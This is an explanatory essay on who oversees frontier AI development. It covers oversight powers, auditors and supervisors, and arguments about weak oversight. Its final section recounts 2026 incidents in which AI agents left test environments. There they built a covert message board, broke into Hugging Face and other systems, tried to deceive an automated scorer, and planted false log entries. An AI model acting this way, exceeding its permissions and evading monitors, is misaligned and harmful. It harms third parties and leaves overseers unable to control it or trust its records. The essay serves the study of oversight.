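# Who Oversees the Development of the Most Powerful AI

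## What oversight of an AI company consists of, and who could provide it

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time, and also the companies that build them. A general-purpose system can do many kinds of work, such as writing a program, summarising a contract or operating a computer. Because the frontier keeps moving, definitions tend to be relative. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, include systems no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. Only a handful of companies work at that level, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

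Oversight is the work of people who see what an AI company or its AI is doing, can challenge it, can stop it, and answer for the result. Some work inside the company and others outside it. AI companies get little outside oversight. Brundage and colleagues, who argue for professional auditing of these companies, write that AI systems get less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, corporate accounts or the food supply. People disagree about how much this matters and who should do something about it.

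### How a model comes to be, and where someone could say no

Developers start by collecting data, much of it from across the internet. They filter it, remove duplicates and sometimes take out material that contains dangerous knowledge. In the next stage, pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its internal connections. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this stage takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Somebody has to approve an expense of that size, so the start of a training run is an early and obvious point where somebody could say no. But people also know least about the model then, because there is nothing yet to test.

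Post-training then prepares the raw model for use. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward outputs they want and penalise those they don't. The reward may come from human judgements or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Developers alternate between this training and testing until the results satisfy them, so there is no clear point at which training ends and checking begins. Training continues by default, which makes a decision to continue easy to miss.

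OpenAI's position on this stage has changed. *AI Governance at the Frontier* (Narayanan, Ji and colleagues, 2025) summarises the company's 2023 approach to risk, under which its governance structure ruled on deployment but not on earlier training decisions. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026), OpenAI says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full evidence-based argument about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power, though OpenAI describes that standard as an aspiration.

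The tests look for two broad kinds of danger. Misuse is harm done by people who use the system for a harmful purpose, such as breaking into computers. Misalignment is the system's pursuit of aims that its developers did not intend. Many companies publish a safety framework, a policy on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. The thresholds in these policies can matter well before a model is released. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Reassuring test results deserve some caution because, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, models had more commonly distinguished tests from real use and found loopholes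 in evaluations over the previous year.

AI companies often use a new model on their own projects, including AI research, before releasing it to the public. This is called internal deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, treats it as a separate stage between research and external deployment, with its own testing and close monitoring. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026) say that developers increasingly use highly capable models to automate research, with limited external oversight. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds that legal obligations mostly begin when a company releases a system to others.

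OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how OpenAI paused limited internal use of a model built for long tasks after staff observed failures that the company's earlier tests had not captured. It built new evaluations and better monitoring before restoring limited use. Because OpenAI found the problem, made the decision and wrote the account, the case is good evidence that an insider can halt internal use, but little evidence of what an outsider could have done.

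Release is the decision that everyone can see. A company may offer the model gradually, to selected customers, or to anyone through a website or a programming interface, while keeping the model on computers it controls. If it instead publishes the weights for download, it cannot recall them. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that until recently outsiders often examined only the final version, shortly before its public release. Apollo, which tests models for signs that they covertly work against their developers, considers that too late, because some of the worst failures could happen while the company is using the model internally. It cites the 2026 incident in which agents in OpenAI's test environments reached another company's systems. That incident happened much earlier in development than a final test would.

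An agent is an AI system that takes many steps towards a goal on its own, using tools such as a computer or the internet. Developers make one by surrounding a model with software that lets it plan, remember and act. Each goal, tool and permission that a person gives an agent is a further decision, and these decisions remain in effect after that person has stopped thinking about them. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent stores its instruction but not the purpose behind it, and keeps running after the person who set it up has moved on. Somebody else then has to know that the agent exists in order to stop it.

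### The four powers

Bank supervision is a familiar example of oversight. Suppose a bank wants to sell a new kind of loan, and an examiner from the state's supervisory agency has a desk in the building. The examiner can read the loan files, talk to the people who wrote them, and require the bank to explain why it expects borrowers to repay. If the explanation is poor, the agency can stop the bank from selling the loan. If the loans go bad anyway, the bank's managers and the agency both have to explain why they allowed them.

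Oversight consists of the powers to see, to challenge and to stop, along with being made to answer, which is more of a burden than a power. These depend on one another. A bank examiner who could freeze a loan but never read a file wouldn't know when to do so, and one who could only read files couldn't stop the bank from losing money.

Rosenbacke and colleagues define control more strictly, as the real ability of identifiable people and bodies to notice serious trouble, contest the decision, and block, halt or limit the action "while intervention can still alter the outcome". Those people must also be accountable for failing to use that ability. Three of the authors work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have an interest in the subject, but the definition is useful even if one rejects the remedies they base on it. It rules out a committee in which nobody in particular decides, and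 a stop that comes too late. Timing matters most when a decision cannot be reversed, such as publishing a model's weights.

Stop authority is the power to halt a training run, a release or a running system. It needs the most care to identify, because people often attribute it to those who can only recommend. Someone who can only send a memo raising concerns to the person with stop authority has the power to challenge.

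Being made to answer for a decision also has two parts, which theorists of public accountability keep separate: a duty to explain it, and the possibility of facing consequences if the explanation is bad. A published record with a name on it secures only the first. The threat of consequences can backfire, as with the surgeon Rosenbacke and colleagues mention, who keeps a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. They would therefore judge a decision by the evidence and warnings available at the time, not by how things turned out. That seems right for AI, where a reckless release may do no harm and a careful one may go wrong, although it gives whoever does the judging a lot of discretion.

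### Technical and institutional control

Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control from institutional control. Technical control concerns whether people can monitor, constrain and shut down an AI system. Institutional control concerns whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to use those technical means. Nobody can use the authority to stop a system that has no working off switch. One of OpenAI's oversight mechanisms illustrates the distinction.

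OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system, announced in November 2026, that tracks the company's research jobs and can stop them. It halts a model's output within 35 seconds "of a decision to intervene". OpenAI designed it to keep working when other systems fail, and if Control Room itself breaks, the models' output stops too. This is impressive technical control, but the 35 seconds begin with the decision. Before that, a monitor has to raise an alert, and a person has to read it, understand it, and have the authority and nerve to interrupt expensive work. Those steps are institutional control, and they could take anywhere from a minute to two months.

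Institutional oversight also depends on technical oversight. A named person with full authority cannot stop what nobody can see, or shut down a system that resists shutdown. Rosenbacke and colleagues acknowledge that their paper deals with the institutional half and assumes the technical one. They argue that when a system acts faster than any person can respond, the real decision is whether to let it run at all, so any refusal must come before it starts.

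### Evaluators, auditors and supervisors

Three kinds of outsider come up constantly in this debate, and writers often blur them.

An evaluator tests a model or reviews a company's safety work and reports the findings, but has no power to stop anything. An embedded evaluator does this from inside the company, with access like an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that the company had begun giving this access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models and will publish its risk assessments. Among other conditions, Anthropic says evaluators should understand how tests go wrong and be independent, and so hold no equity in the company. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a similar pilot at OpenAI, in which six people from Apollo work inside the company for four months under agreed limits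 on access.

An auditor checks whether a company does what a standard, a law or its own policy says. An evaluator can find out what a model is able to do without any such standard. Brundage and colleagues use "audit" more broadly, for work that both confirms a company's claims and evaluates its systems and practices against standards, based on deep access to non-public information. They want outsiders to do it because companies that judge their own safety are "checking their own homework", and because public documents leave out much that matters, some of it for good security reasons. Several of Brundage's co-authors work for organisations that carry out such assessments, including METR and Apollo.

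A supervisor is an independent overseer with continuous access to a company and the power to order it to stop. Bank examiners work for a supervisor funded by the state or a levy on the industry, so a bank cannot end an awkward inquiry by withholding payment. The supervisor's powers escalate in steps that everyone knows in advance, from a question to a warning to an order. At the highest step, it can freeze a product, block a dividend or make the bank raise more capital. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that embedded evaluation copies this model's practice of working inside the company but leaves out the independent funding, the escalating steps and the power to act. In October 2026 they could find no frontier company that had described who outside the company could stop anything.

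They call such an evaluator an auditor, and object that an audit arrives after the training run. This is true of the yearly audit of a company's accounts, but it applies less to the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, which includes continuous monitoring and new reviews after major changes. The stronger objection is that an auditor has no power to stop development, a concern that evaluators themselves partly share. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if its findings have little influence on decisions about development.

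Having a supervisor does not guarantee effective oversight either. The Swiss financial regulator, FINMA, had broad powers over the bank Credit Suisse and had expressed concerns for years. It used many of those powers but never the strongest, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023.

### Who could hold these powers

Proposals for governing AI differ on who should do the work. Narayanan and colleagues compared five American proposals. OpenAI's 2023 approach gave most tasks to its own teams, with some help from outside testers. A plan from the AI Now Institute and two other civil society groups divided them among Congress, federal agencies, independent auditors and the companies. The table lists the main candidates and the oversight role each could have in principle, if a contract, company rules or law provided for it.

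| Possible overseer | See | Challenge | Stop | Answer for the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executives | Anything in the company | Any plan | Any run, release or running system | To the board and the courts |
| Boards | What executives report, and more on request | Executives' reasons | By instructing or replacing executives | To shareholders and the courts |
| Staff | Their own work, at first hand | By objecting inside or speaking publicly | Only with delegated authority | If named as the person who decided |
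| Investors | What the company discloses | By questions and votes | Indirectly, by refusing money | To the people whose money they manage |
| Outside evaluators | What their access agreement covers | By reporting findings | No | Mainly with their reputation |
| Governments | What the law lets them demand | By questions and warnings | By legal order | To voters, legislatures and courts |
| Courts | Evidence in a case | By testing each side's reasons | By injunction, once someone sues | Through appeal |
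| Customers | The product and its documents | By questions before buying | Their own use only | To their own clients or patients |

Executives come closest to holding everything in the table day to day. But they also run companies competing to build more capable systems quickly, and Brundage and colleagues see a structural conflict of interest when those companies judge whether their own systems are too risky to release. A government could hold as much, but only if the law provides for it and the government employs people who understand what they are examining. Investors and customers can make it expensive for a company to ignore their refusal, but they usually don't see the training runs that should concern them.

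Oversight of an AI company has to be assessed separately for each decision, from starting a training run to leaving an agent switched on, by asking who has the power to stop it and whether they could use that power in time. Asking whether the company has oversight in general is not much help, because it may have a careful release committee but nobody with authority over what its agents do in testing, or an excellent off switch but no agreement on who may press it.

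## The argument that weak oversight, not malice, is the main danger

Some people who study AI risk argue that the main danger is powerful AI combined with weak oversight, and that harm can happen without anyone intending it. The argument predates all of the frontier AI companies. Its early versions addressed different problems, and some support today's conclusion less well than they seem to.

### Where the argument came from

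The earliest clear statement of this argument is Norbert Wiener's *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Wiener, a mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), objected to the common belief that people can always interfere with a machine they have built. He argued that a machine can escape its operators' control by being faster than they are, even if it isn't cleverer. In one of his examples, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output may go bankrupt making bottles that can't be sold before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

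The owner can turn the factory off at any time but does not know when to do so. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but the patient cannot stand up because they get no signal about where their limbs are. Wiener also argued that if people cannot interfere with a machine once they have started it, they had better give it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation".

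The physicist Stephen Hawking made the point about goals famous in a Reddit question-and-answer session, which appears in Tegmark (2015), *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI*. A teacher had asked how to correct students who expected evil robots. Hawking replied that "the real risk with AI isn't malice but competence", and compared humanity to ants whose anthill is in the way of a hydroelectric project run by an engineer who doesn't hate ants. But this comparison is about goals and doesn't address oversight, since the ants could not have stopped the dam however well they had organised themselves.

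The computer scientist Stuart Russell developed the same worry in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. A machine that pursues a fixed goal very well will do damage if its designers left out something they care about. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) relate Russell's discussion to what they call the capability-control gap, G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t). C_AI(t) is what AI systems can do at time t, and C_control(t) is the combined ability of developers, governments and technical systems to understand, monitor and interrupt them. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so the formula is shorthand. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a widening gap does not prove danger, since safeguards may still be more than adequate, and that a steady gap may already be unsafe.

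The sociologist Charles Perrow studied industrial accidents. In 1979 over half the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania melted after four failures, one of them in a newly installed safety device. Operators could easily have handled any one of the failures alone. Together the failures produced misleading readings, and the operators made things worse by following their training. According to *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia article on Perrow's theory, such accidents are inevitable, though rare, in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and are so tightly coupled that one failure quickly sets off another. In the purest cases nobody did anything seriously wrong. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) applies related ideas from safety engineering to AI, including the finding that accidents can happen when no component has failed.

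Perrow's theory only partly supports the case for better oversight. If some accidents are unavoidable, closer oversight will not prevent them, and Perrow recommends abandoning or redesigning the most dangerous systems. Disasters that the article classes as avoidable, such as the chemical leak at Bhopal and the explosion at Chernobyl, fit the oversight argument better. The article blames preventable accidents partly on pressure to produce and on investigators with something to protect. Even an inspection may do little good. A federal agency inspected another Union Carbide plant, in West Virginia, and declared it very safe shortly before a leak there. After the leak, the same agency called the plant an accident waiting to happen.

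Other researchers studied organisations that run dangerous technology with few accidents, and attributed their success to training, learning from experience and attention to safety at every level. Dietterich (2018), in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, argues that people and AI together must meet that standard in high-risk uses. The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against accidents and near misses in the American nuclear defence system and found this more hopeful one inadequate.

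### The premises, and whose malice they leave out

Put together from these pieces, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. AI systems sometimes fail seriously even when the people who build and use them mean no harm.
2. The more capable a system is, the more damage an uncaught failure can do.
3. Good oversight would catch most of these failures in time.
4. Oversight is not improving fast enough to offset the growing damage.
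5. Failures that get past weak oversight will do more harm than any other danger from AI.

Conclusion: the main danger is great capability joined to weak oversight, and it does not depend on anyone's ill will.

There is good evidence that serious failures do not require ill will. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. The car detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the unit. Nobody wanted a death, but someone with the authority to forbid road tests without the brake might have prevented it.

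Some experts also support the claim that oversight is falling behind. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2024), Anderljung and Korinek wrote that building an apartment block involved more public oversight than building a frontier model. In July 2026, a United Nations panel of 40 scientists and other experts warned that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's capabilities. In *AI explained*, a UN summary of the panel's report, Dickinson adds that companies carry out many of the safety assessments themselves. These are expert judgements, and nobody has measured how much harm the trend will cause.

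"No malice" can describe the developer, the user or the machine, and different premises depend on each.

A developer without malice does not want anyone hurt, but can still deserve a great deal of blame. In a discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, one commenter places negligence between accident and misuse, and another, Rohin Shah, points out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. The argument also depends on developers being reasonably honest with their overseers. Otherwise, even good oversight will not catch most failures, because a company that hides bad test results can mislead a reviewer who would have spotted an innocent mistake.

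The claim that failures do more harm as AI becomes more capable doesn't depend on whether users are malicious, but the ranking in the fifth premise holds only if deliberate misuse does less harm than uncaught failures.

The important question for an overseer is whether an AI system acts to evade its checks, and it doesn't matter whether the system feels hatred. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) distinguishes misalignment from accidents, in which people or AI systems cause harm without realising it. Sienicki and Sienicki say that more resources or continued operation could help a system achieve almost any goal, though they don't think every capable AI must seek power. If a system evades its checks, good oversight may no longer catch most failures.

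### Twenty failures a year

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company's AI systems have 20 serious failures a year and oversight catches 95% of them in time. One failure a year gets through, and we can call the harm it does one unit. If each uncaught failure in the next generation of systems is ten times as harmful, the same checking lets through ten units of harm a year. To get back to one unit a year, the company can miss only one failure every ten years, which means catching 99.5% of them.

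Expected harm is N × (1 − c) × L, where N is the number of serious failures, c is the share caught in time, and L is the harm from each one that gets through. If L rises tenfold and N stays the same, the share missed has to fall to a tenth of what it was to keep expected harm the same.

| Situation | Failures a year | Caught in time | Uncaught | Cost of each | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
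| Present systems | 20 | 95% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Costlier failures, same checking | 20 | 95% | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Costlier failures, better checking | 20 | 99.5% | 0.1 | 10 | 1 |
| Costlier failures, and an adversary who knows what the checks miss | 20 | 0% | 20 | 10 | 200 |

Reducing the number of failures would work as well as better checking. Two failures a year, with 95% caught, would also give one unit of harm. But more capable systems do not automatically fail less. In a 2026 conference talk, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Arvind Narayanan reported that the accuracy of models from three frontier companies had risen sharply over about two years, while their reliability, which includes consistency and the ability to recover from errors, had risen by only five or ten percentage points. Reliability in this sense is not a count of serious failures, but its small rise gives little reason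 to expect a tenfold drop in them.

An obvious way to reach 99.5% is to add a second check that catches nine-tenths of what the first one misses. This works only if the two checks tend to miss different problems. If both rely on the same tests, or on the model's own account of what it did, the second may add almost nothing. An average over many years is also a poor guide when a single failure could be permanent, because there may be no later years to include.

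So far the failures have happened by chance. Suppose the checks always catch 19 kinds of failure and always miss a twentieth. If chance failures are spread evenly across the kinds, one in twenty gets through. A person who wants to do harm and discovers the twentieth kind will use it every time, so the catch rate drops from 95% to zero even though the checks haven't changed. If the checks instead miss 5% of attempts at random, the adversary can't pick a method that always works but can keep trying, and 14 attempts give a better than even chance of getting one through. If the checks catch 99.5% of attempts, it takes 139. Better checking therefore still helps, particularly if someone notices the earlier failed attempts.

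A machine can be the adversary too. If it can tell which of its actions people will examine, it can behave well in those and badly in others. Ordinary training can have a similar effect without any plan. When developers retrain a model until it passes their tests, they remove the failures the tests detect and leave the ones the tests miss. The rate at which oversight catches honest mistakes is therefore an upper limit, perhaps a very loose one, on how often it will catch failures selected to escape detection, whether by a machine or by training.

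### Misuse as the larger danger

People who rank misuse first can start from the last row of the table. Attackers look for gaps, and they can move quickly because, as Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), they need not wait for organisations to adopt new technology, which is a slow process. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that publicly available capabilities trail frontier ones by a few months at most. Safeguards inside a model are weak protection once anyone can download it. Anderljung and Korinek cite a study in which researchers removed the safety filters from one of Meta's models for less than $200. A model often can't recognise misuse either. For example, a request for a persuasive email looks the same whether it comes from a marketing department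 or a fraudster.

On this view, a company could have exemplary oversight of its own systems and still supply the model an attacker uses. Supporters of the oversight argument can reply that companies decide who gets access to a model, whether to publish its weights, and whether to give defenders time to repair their software before release. Overseers can challenge all those decisions. But if a freely available model catches up within months, oversight of the leading company does little more than delay misuse by those months. After that, protection depends on things like email filters, software repairs and the screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which makes misuse the hardest case for the claim that weak oversight is the main danger.

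### Misalignment that no overseer can correct

Wiener made a version of this objection in 1960 with an analogy to slavery. Slaveholders wanted slaves to be both intelligent and obedient, but complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. The modern version is that a sufficiently capable system with aims of its own would behave well under examination, gather resources and wait. Past some level of capability, no overseer could detect or undo this, so a larger or more independent oversight body would make no difference.

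Yoshua Bengio, a co-chair of the United Nations panel, has cited growing evidence of deceptive behaviour in AI. He says science cannot currently guarantee that more capable systems won't cause catastrophic harm, on their own or because of malicious users. This uncertainty falls well short of showing that AI systems cannot be corrected, and nobody knows how capable they would have to be for correction to become impossible. Overseers also have advantages over the systems they examine, since they can inspect a model's internal workings and use other AI systems to look for deception.

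The better reply is that even if nobody could correct a misaligned system once it was running, people could still decide not to build it or switch it on, and they would need the authority to stop the project for that decision to hold. So someone who believes misalignment can't be corrected has reason to want strong oversight early. Their view does rule out the version of the oversight argument in which development goes ahead regardless and good reviewers deal with problems as they come up.

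### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor are more optimistic in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity, which transformed industry slowly, as factory owners needed about 40 years to reorganise their buildings around it. In their view, society would have similar time to adapt to AI, and could control it in many ways without a person approving every action. For example, automatic circuit breakers can halt a system that crosses a safety limit, and access rules can limit it to the permissions its task requires.

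Narayanan and Kapoor also expect markets to help, because badly controlled AI makes too many errors to be good business. Among self-driving car companies, the cautious Waymo did better than Cruise and Uber. Where companies have cut corners to compete, as American meatpackers and steamboat operators once did, regulation ended the race by making them bear the cost. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment speculative, since a system that took its orders too literally would fail in minor jobs long before anyone trusted it with important ones.

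The later essays are more qualified. In May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan stressed that their argument about slow adoption applies to jobs, and that misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new capability. They were responding to *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026), which accepted their economics but doubted their optimism about safety. In July, Narayanan said the framework holds "unless and until" some discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work to build their successors. He took that possibility seriously but denied that it would automatically lead to superintelligence.

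Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about that condition. Trials in minor jobs protect the public if the danger begins when customers adopt a product, but in 2026 AI agents left their test environments before anyone had adopted them. The example of self-driving cars also depends on oversight that already exists. A crash has an identifiable cause, and a regulator can take away a licence, as happened to Cruise. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves contrast this with social media, where harm is hard to trace and regulators acted slowly. *AI is Not Normal Technology* also objects that gradual effects don't show that AI is a tool like earlier ones.

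Existing institutions can manage a technology when they can see what it does and stop it, and when the first disasters are small enough to learn from. Narayanan and Kapoor make a good case that many AI products meet these conditions. It is much less clear that a training run inside a frontier company does.

### Power in the hands of the overseer

An institution that could see everything the leading AI companies were doing, and stop any of it, would hold enormous power. It might use that power to punish critics or keep the best systems for itself, or it might come to serve the companies it was meant to restrain. Kapoor and Narayanan warn that governments trying to keep dangerous capabilities scarce would have to require licences for models and control what researchers may publish. They see an early example of such control in the US government's designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk.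 They recall that the government once criminally investigated a programmer for releasing encryption software, the technology that later secured online banking. The government eventually rolled back its restrictions on encryption, but a restriction on AI might last longer.

Governments also use AI themselves. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* argues that it would be unwise to rely on the executive branch's good faith to govern its own systems, and proposes that Congress approve certain high-risk uses in advance. This suggests that dividing oversight could partly answer the concern about abuse. One body could inspect AI development and another could have the power to stop it, with courts able to review both. Leaving the companies alone would also keep power concentrated, in the hands of their executives. A central power to stop AI development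 could still be abused, and the people who rank this danger first are right that a badly designed overseer could be worse than none.

The claim that weak oversight is the main danger is informative only if some dangers don't count as weak oversight. If an abusive overseer counts because nobody oversaw the overseer well enough, the term could cover every danger.

### Harm with no single failure

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a danger that counting caught and uncaught failures doesn't cover. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because people steer them deliberately, by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because they need human workers and minds to function. In the United States, about 60% of national income has gone to labour for over a century. If AI replaces most of that labour, people lose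 wages and bargaining power, and a state that lives on taxes from AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens. Companies that grow rich from the change can then use their money to influence the rules.

People could gradually lose control even if no system malfunctions and no AI seeks power. Each manager who replaces a department with AI may be making a sensible decision that any auditor would approve. Kulveit and colleagues expect competition to put companies that keep strict human oversight at a disadvantage, and think AI labour may become too fast, large and complex for people to supervise. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping this loss of control.

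This scenario is a version of the oversight argument because people gradually lose the ability to see, challenge and stop what affects them. But better oversight inside AI companies would address only a small part of the problem, because the decisions that matter are spread across the economy. The scenario is also a forecast, and *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. Narayanan and Kapoor take slow, systemic harms seriously but doubt that they would threaten human survival.

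### A comparative claim and a weaker one

Calling weak oversight the main danger means comparing it with every other danger, which requires estimates that nobody has. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that probabilities of AI catastrophe lack a sound basis because there are too few similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from. If they are right, their argument weakens any confident ranking of the dangers, including those that put misuse or misalignment first.

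A more modest claim is that weak oversight makes the other dangers worse. For this to be true, overseers would only need to sometimes notice a problem and act on it in time. The claim fits the Uber crash, where somebody could have left the automatic braking on, and misuse, where a company can delay a release while others fix their software. It also fits misalignment, as long as people can detect the misalignment or refuse to run the system. It fits gradual disempowerment least well, and it doesn't mean that every new overseer is an improvement, as the inspectors in West Virginia showed.

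The weaker claim, that poor oversight is a danger whether or not it is the main one, is enough to justify strengthening oversight. But how to divide a limited budget between examiners inside AI companies and protecting a hospital's computers from attack still depends on which danger is larger.

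## The 2026 incidents in which AI agents left their test environments

Between May and July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI repeatedly got out of the closed environments where the company was training and testing them. In July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI had asked them to do this. Staff had seen some of the agents' activity by late May, but OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had locked them out.

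OpenAI published a technical report on the incident on 26 August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) appeared the same day, written by two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The United Nations' expert panel, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published a brief titled *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* on 21 September.

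### What the agents did and what staff knew

The incidents began with tasks that the agents couldn't do. On 8 May, during training, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet exercise, which depended on internet files that the agent had no permission to reach. The agent kept trying, and attempted to get online through an internal service that supplied agents with software. Four days later another agent, also missing a file, left a note on that service asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found notes there and added their own, turning the service into an improvised message board.

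| Date in 2026 | The agents | OpenAI's staff |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reach the internet through the service | Around this time, one team sees the message board and the forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gain administrator rights over the service | A monitoring tool raises an alert; on-call staff trace it to a security test and advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | Overload the service, which fails | Discover the intrusion, take the service offline, rebuild it and report the flaw to the software's maker |
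| 7–8 July | Get back online and start a new message board | Restart the tests |
| 11–13 July | Break into Hugging Face, which locks them out on the 13th | Unaware of the break-in |
| 19 July | Break further into OpenAI's own systems | Receive another alert and begin stopping the tests five and a half hours later |
| 20–21 July | | Link the agents to the break-in, tell Hugging Face, then tell the public |
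| 25 July | | Stop all training and use of the research model mainly responsible |

The tests in June and July came from ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which a model must break into a piece of software through a particular weakness. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. In OpenAI's own testing, 198 of the exercises had never been solved by any model, and 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198.

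The June alert was probably the best chance to prevent the break-in at Hugging Face two weeks later. The people who responded to it worked out that agents were using the service as a message board. People at OpenAI had by then noticed the board twice, but the company says that in early July neither the board nor its significance was apparent to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. OpenAI doesn't say in its report whether the team that saw the board in May told anyone.

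OpenAI intervened in July, but it treated the episode as a software break-in. Staff repaired the software and restarted the agents. But the research model had done part of its training while the message board existed, and the day after the restart its agents found a new way to leave one another messages. METR counted about 1,200 agents on the new board, about 700 of which joined the attack on Hugging Face.

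Hugging Face announced on 16 July that somebody had broken into its systems. The next day OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected. After the alert of 19 July, investigators found Hugging Face login credentials among the agents' files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in. Rosenbacke and colleagues, summarising the UN brief, write that engineers had seen unauthorised traffic in May but did not understand its wider significance until a July audit, almost eight weeks later.

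### Where the accounts differ

OpenAI describes agents that tried to cheat by finding the answers online. METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored. Early on, the agents had worked out how to produce a correct final answer to any exercise. But they believed that an automated scorer would read the record of their actions and fail any agent that had not used the prescribed weakness. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to fool this scorer. According to METR, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in their answers.

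This difference matters because an agent that studies how to deceive the scorer is trying to defeat oversight, not just cheating on a test by stealing answers. The evidence for METR's version is good but not conclusive. Among 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour, METR's software classified about 60% as mainly seeking information about the scorer and about 30% as mainly seeking solutions or other agents' records. METR adds that the two motives were often hard to tell apart.

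The accounts also seem to conflict about the agents' records. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors finally see. METR found false entries, all apparently small trials, in about 7% of the transcripts it examined. Both may be right if OpenAI means that no agent rewrote a log afterwards, since METR found no successful case of that either. Even so, the false entries would have misled a reviewer who took those transcripts at face value.

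OpenAI calls the incident "an outlier scenario" that arose from impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages between agents. In *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the UN panel's announcement of its brief, Yoshua Bengio says this is not the only time misaligned goals have been observed. OpenAI's findings partly support him. In one training run that contributed to the research model, agents probed forbidden parts of their environment more often as training went on, and OpenAI found cases where training had rewarded this.

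METR's investigation was independent within limits that OpenAI set. OpenAI chose the dates, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove confidential details, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions was removed without a note in the text. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they relied heavily on an AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read them. That model had also taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled the investigators.

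The events of May and OpenAI's handling of the incident fell outside the agreed scope. Outsiders have therefore examined what the agents did, but almost all the information about what OpenAI's staff knew and decided, which matters more for oversight, comes from the company itself.

### Anthropic's search of its own records

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), on 23 July the company began reviewing 141,006 test runs in which a Claude model could have reached the internet. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day and had found three incidents by the next day. On 27 July it notified the affected organisations and Irregular, the partner that had built the tests. Neither of the two organisations it managed to reach had noticed an intrusion.

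In August, while gathering records for METR, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. In all four cases, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

| Claude model | What it did | Whether it stopped |
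|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into third parties' systems | Tried to abandon its task, could not, and went on |
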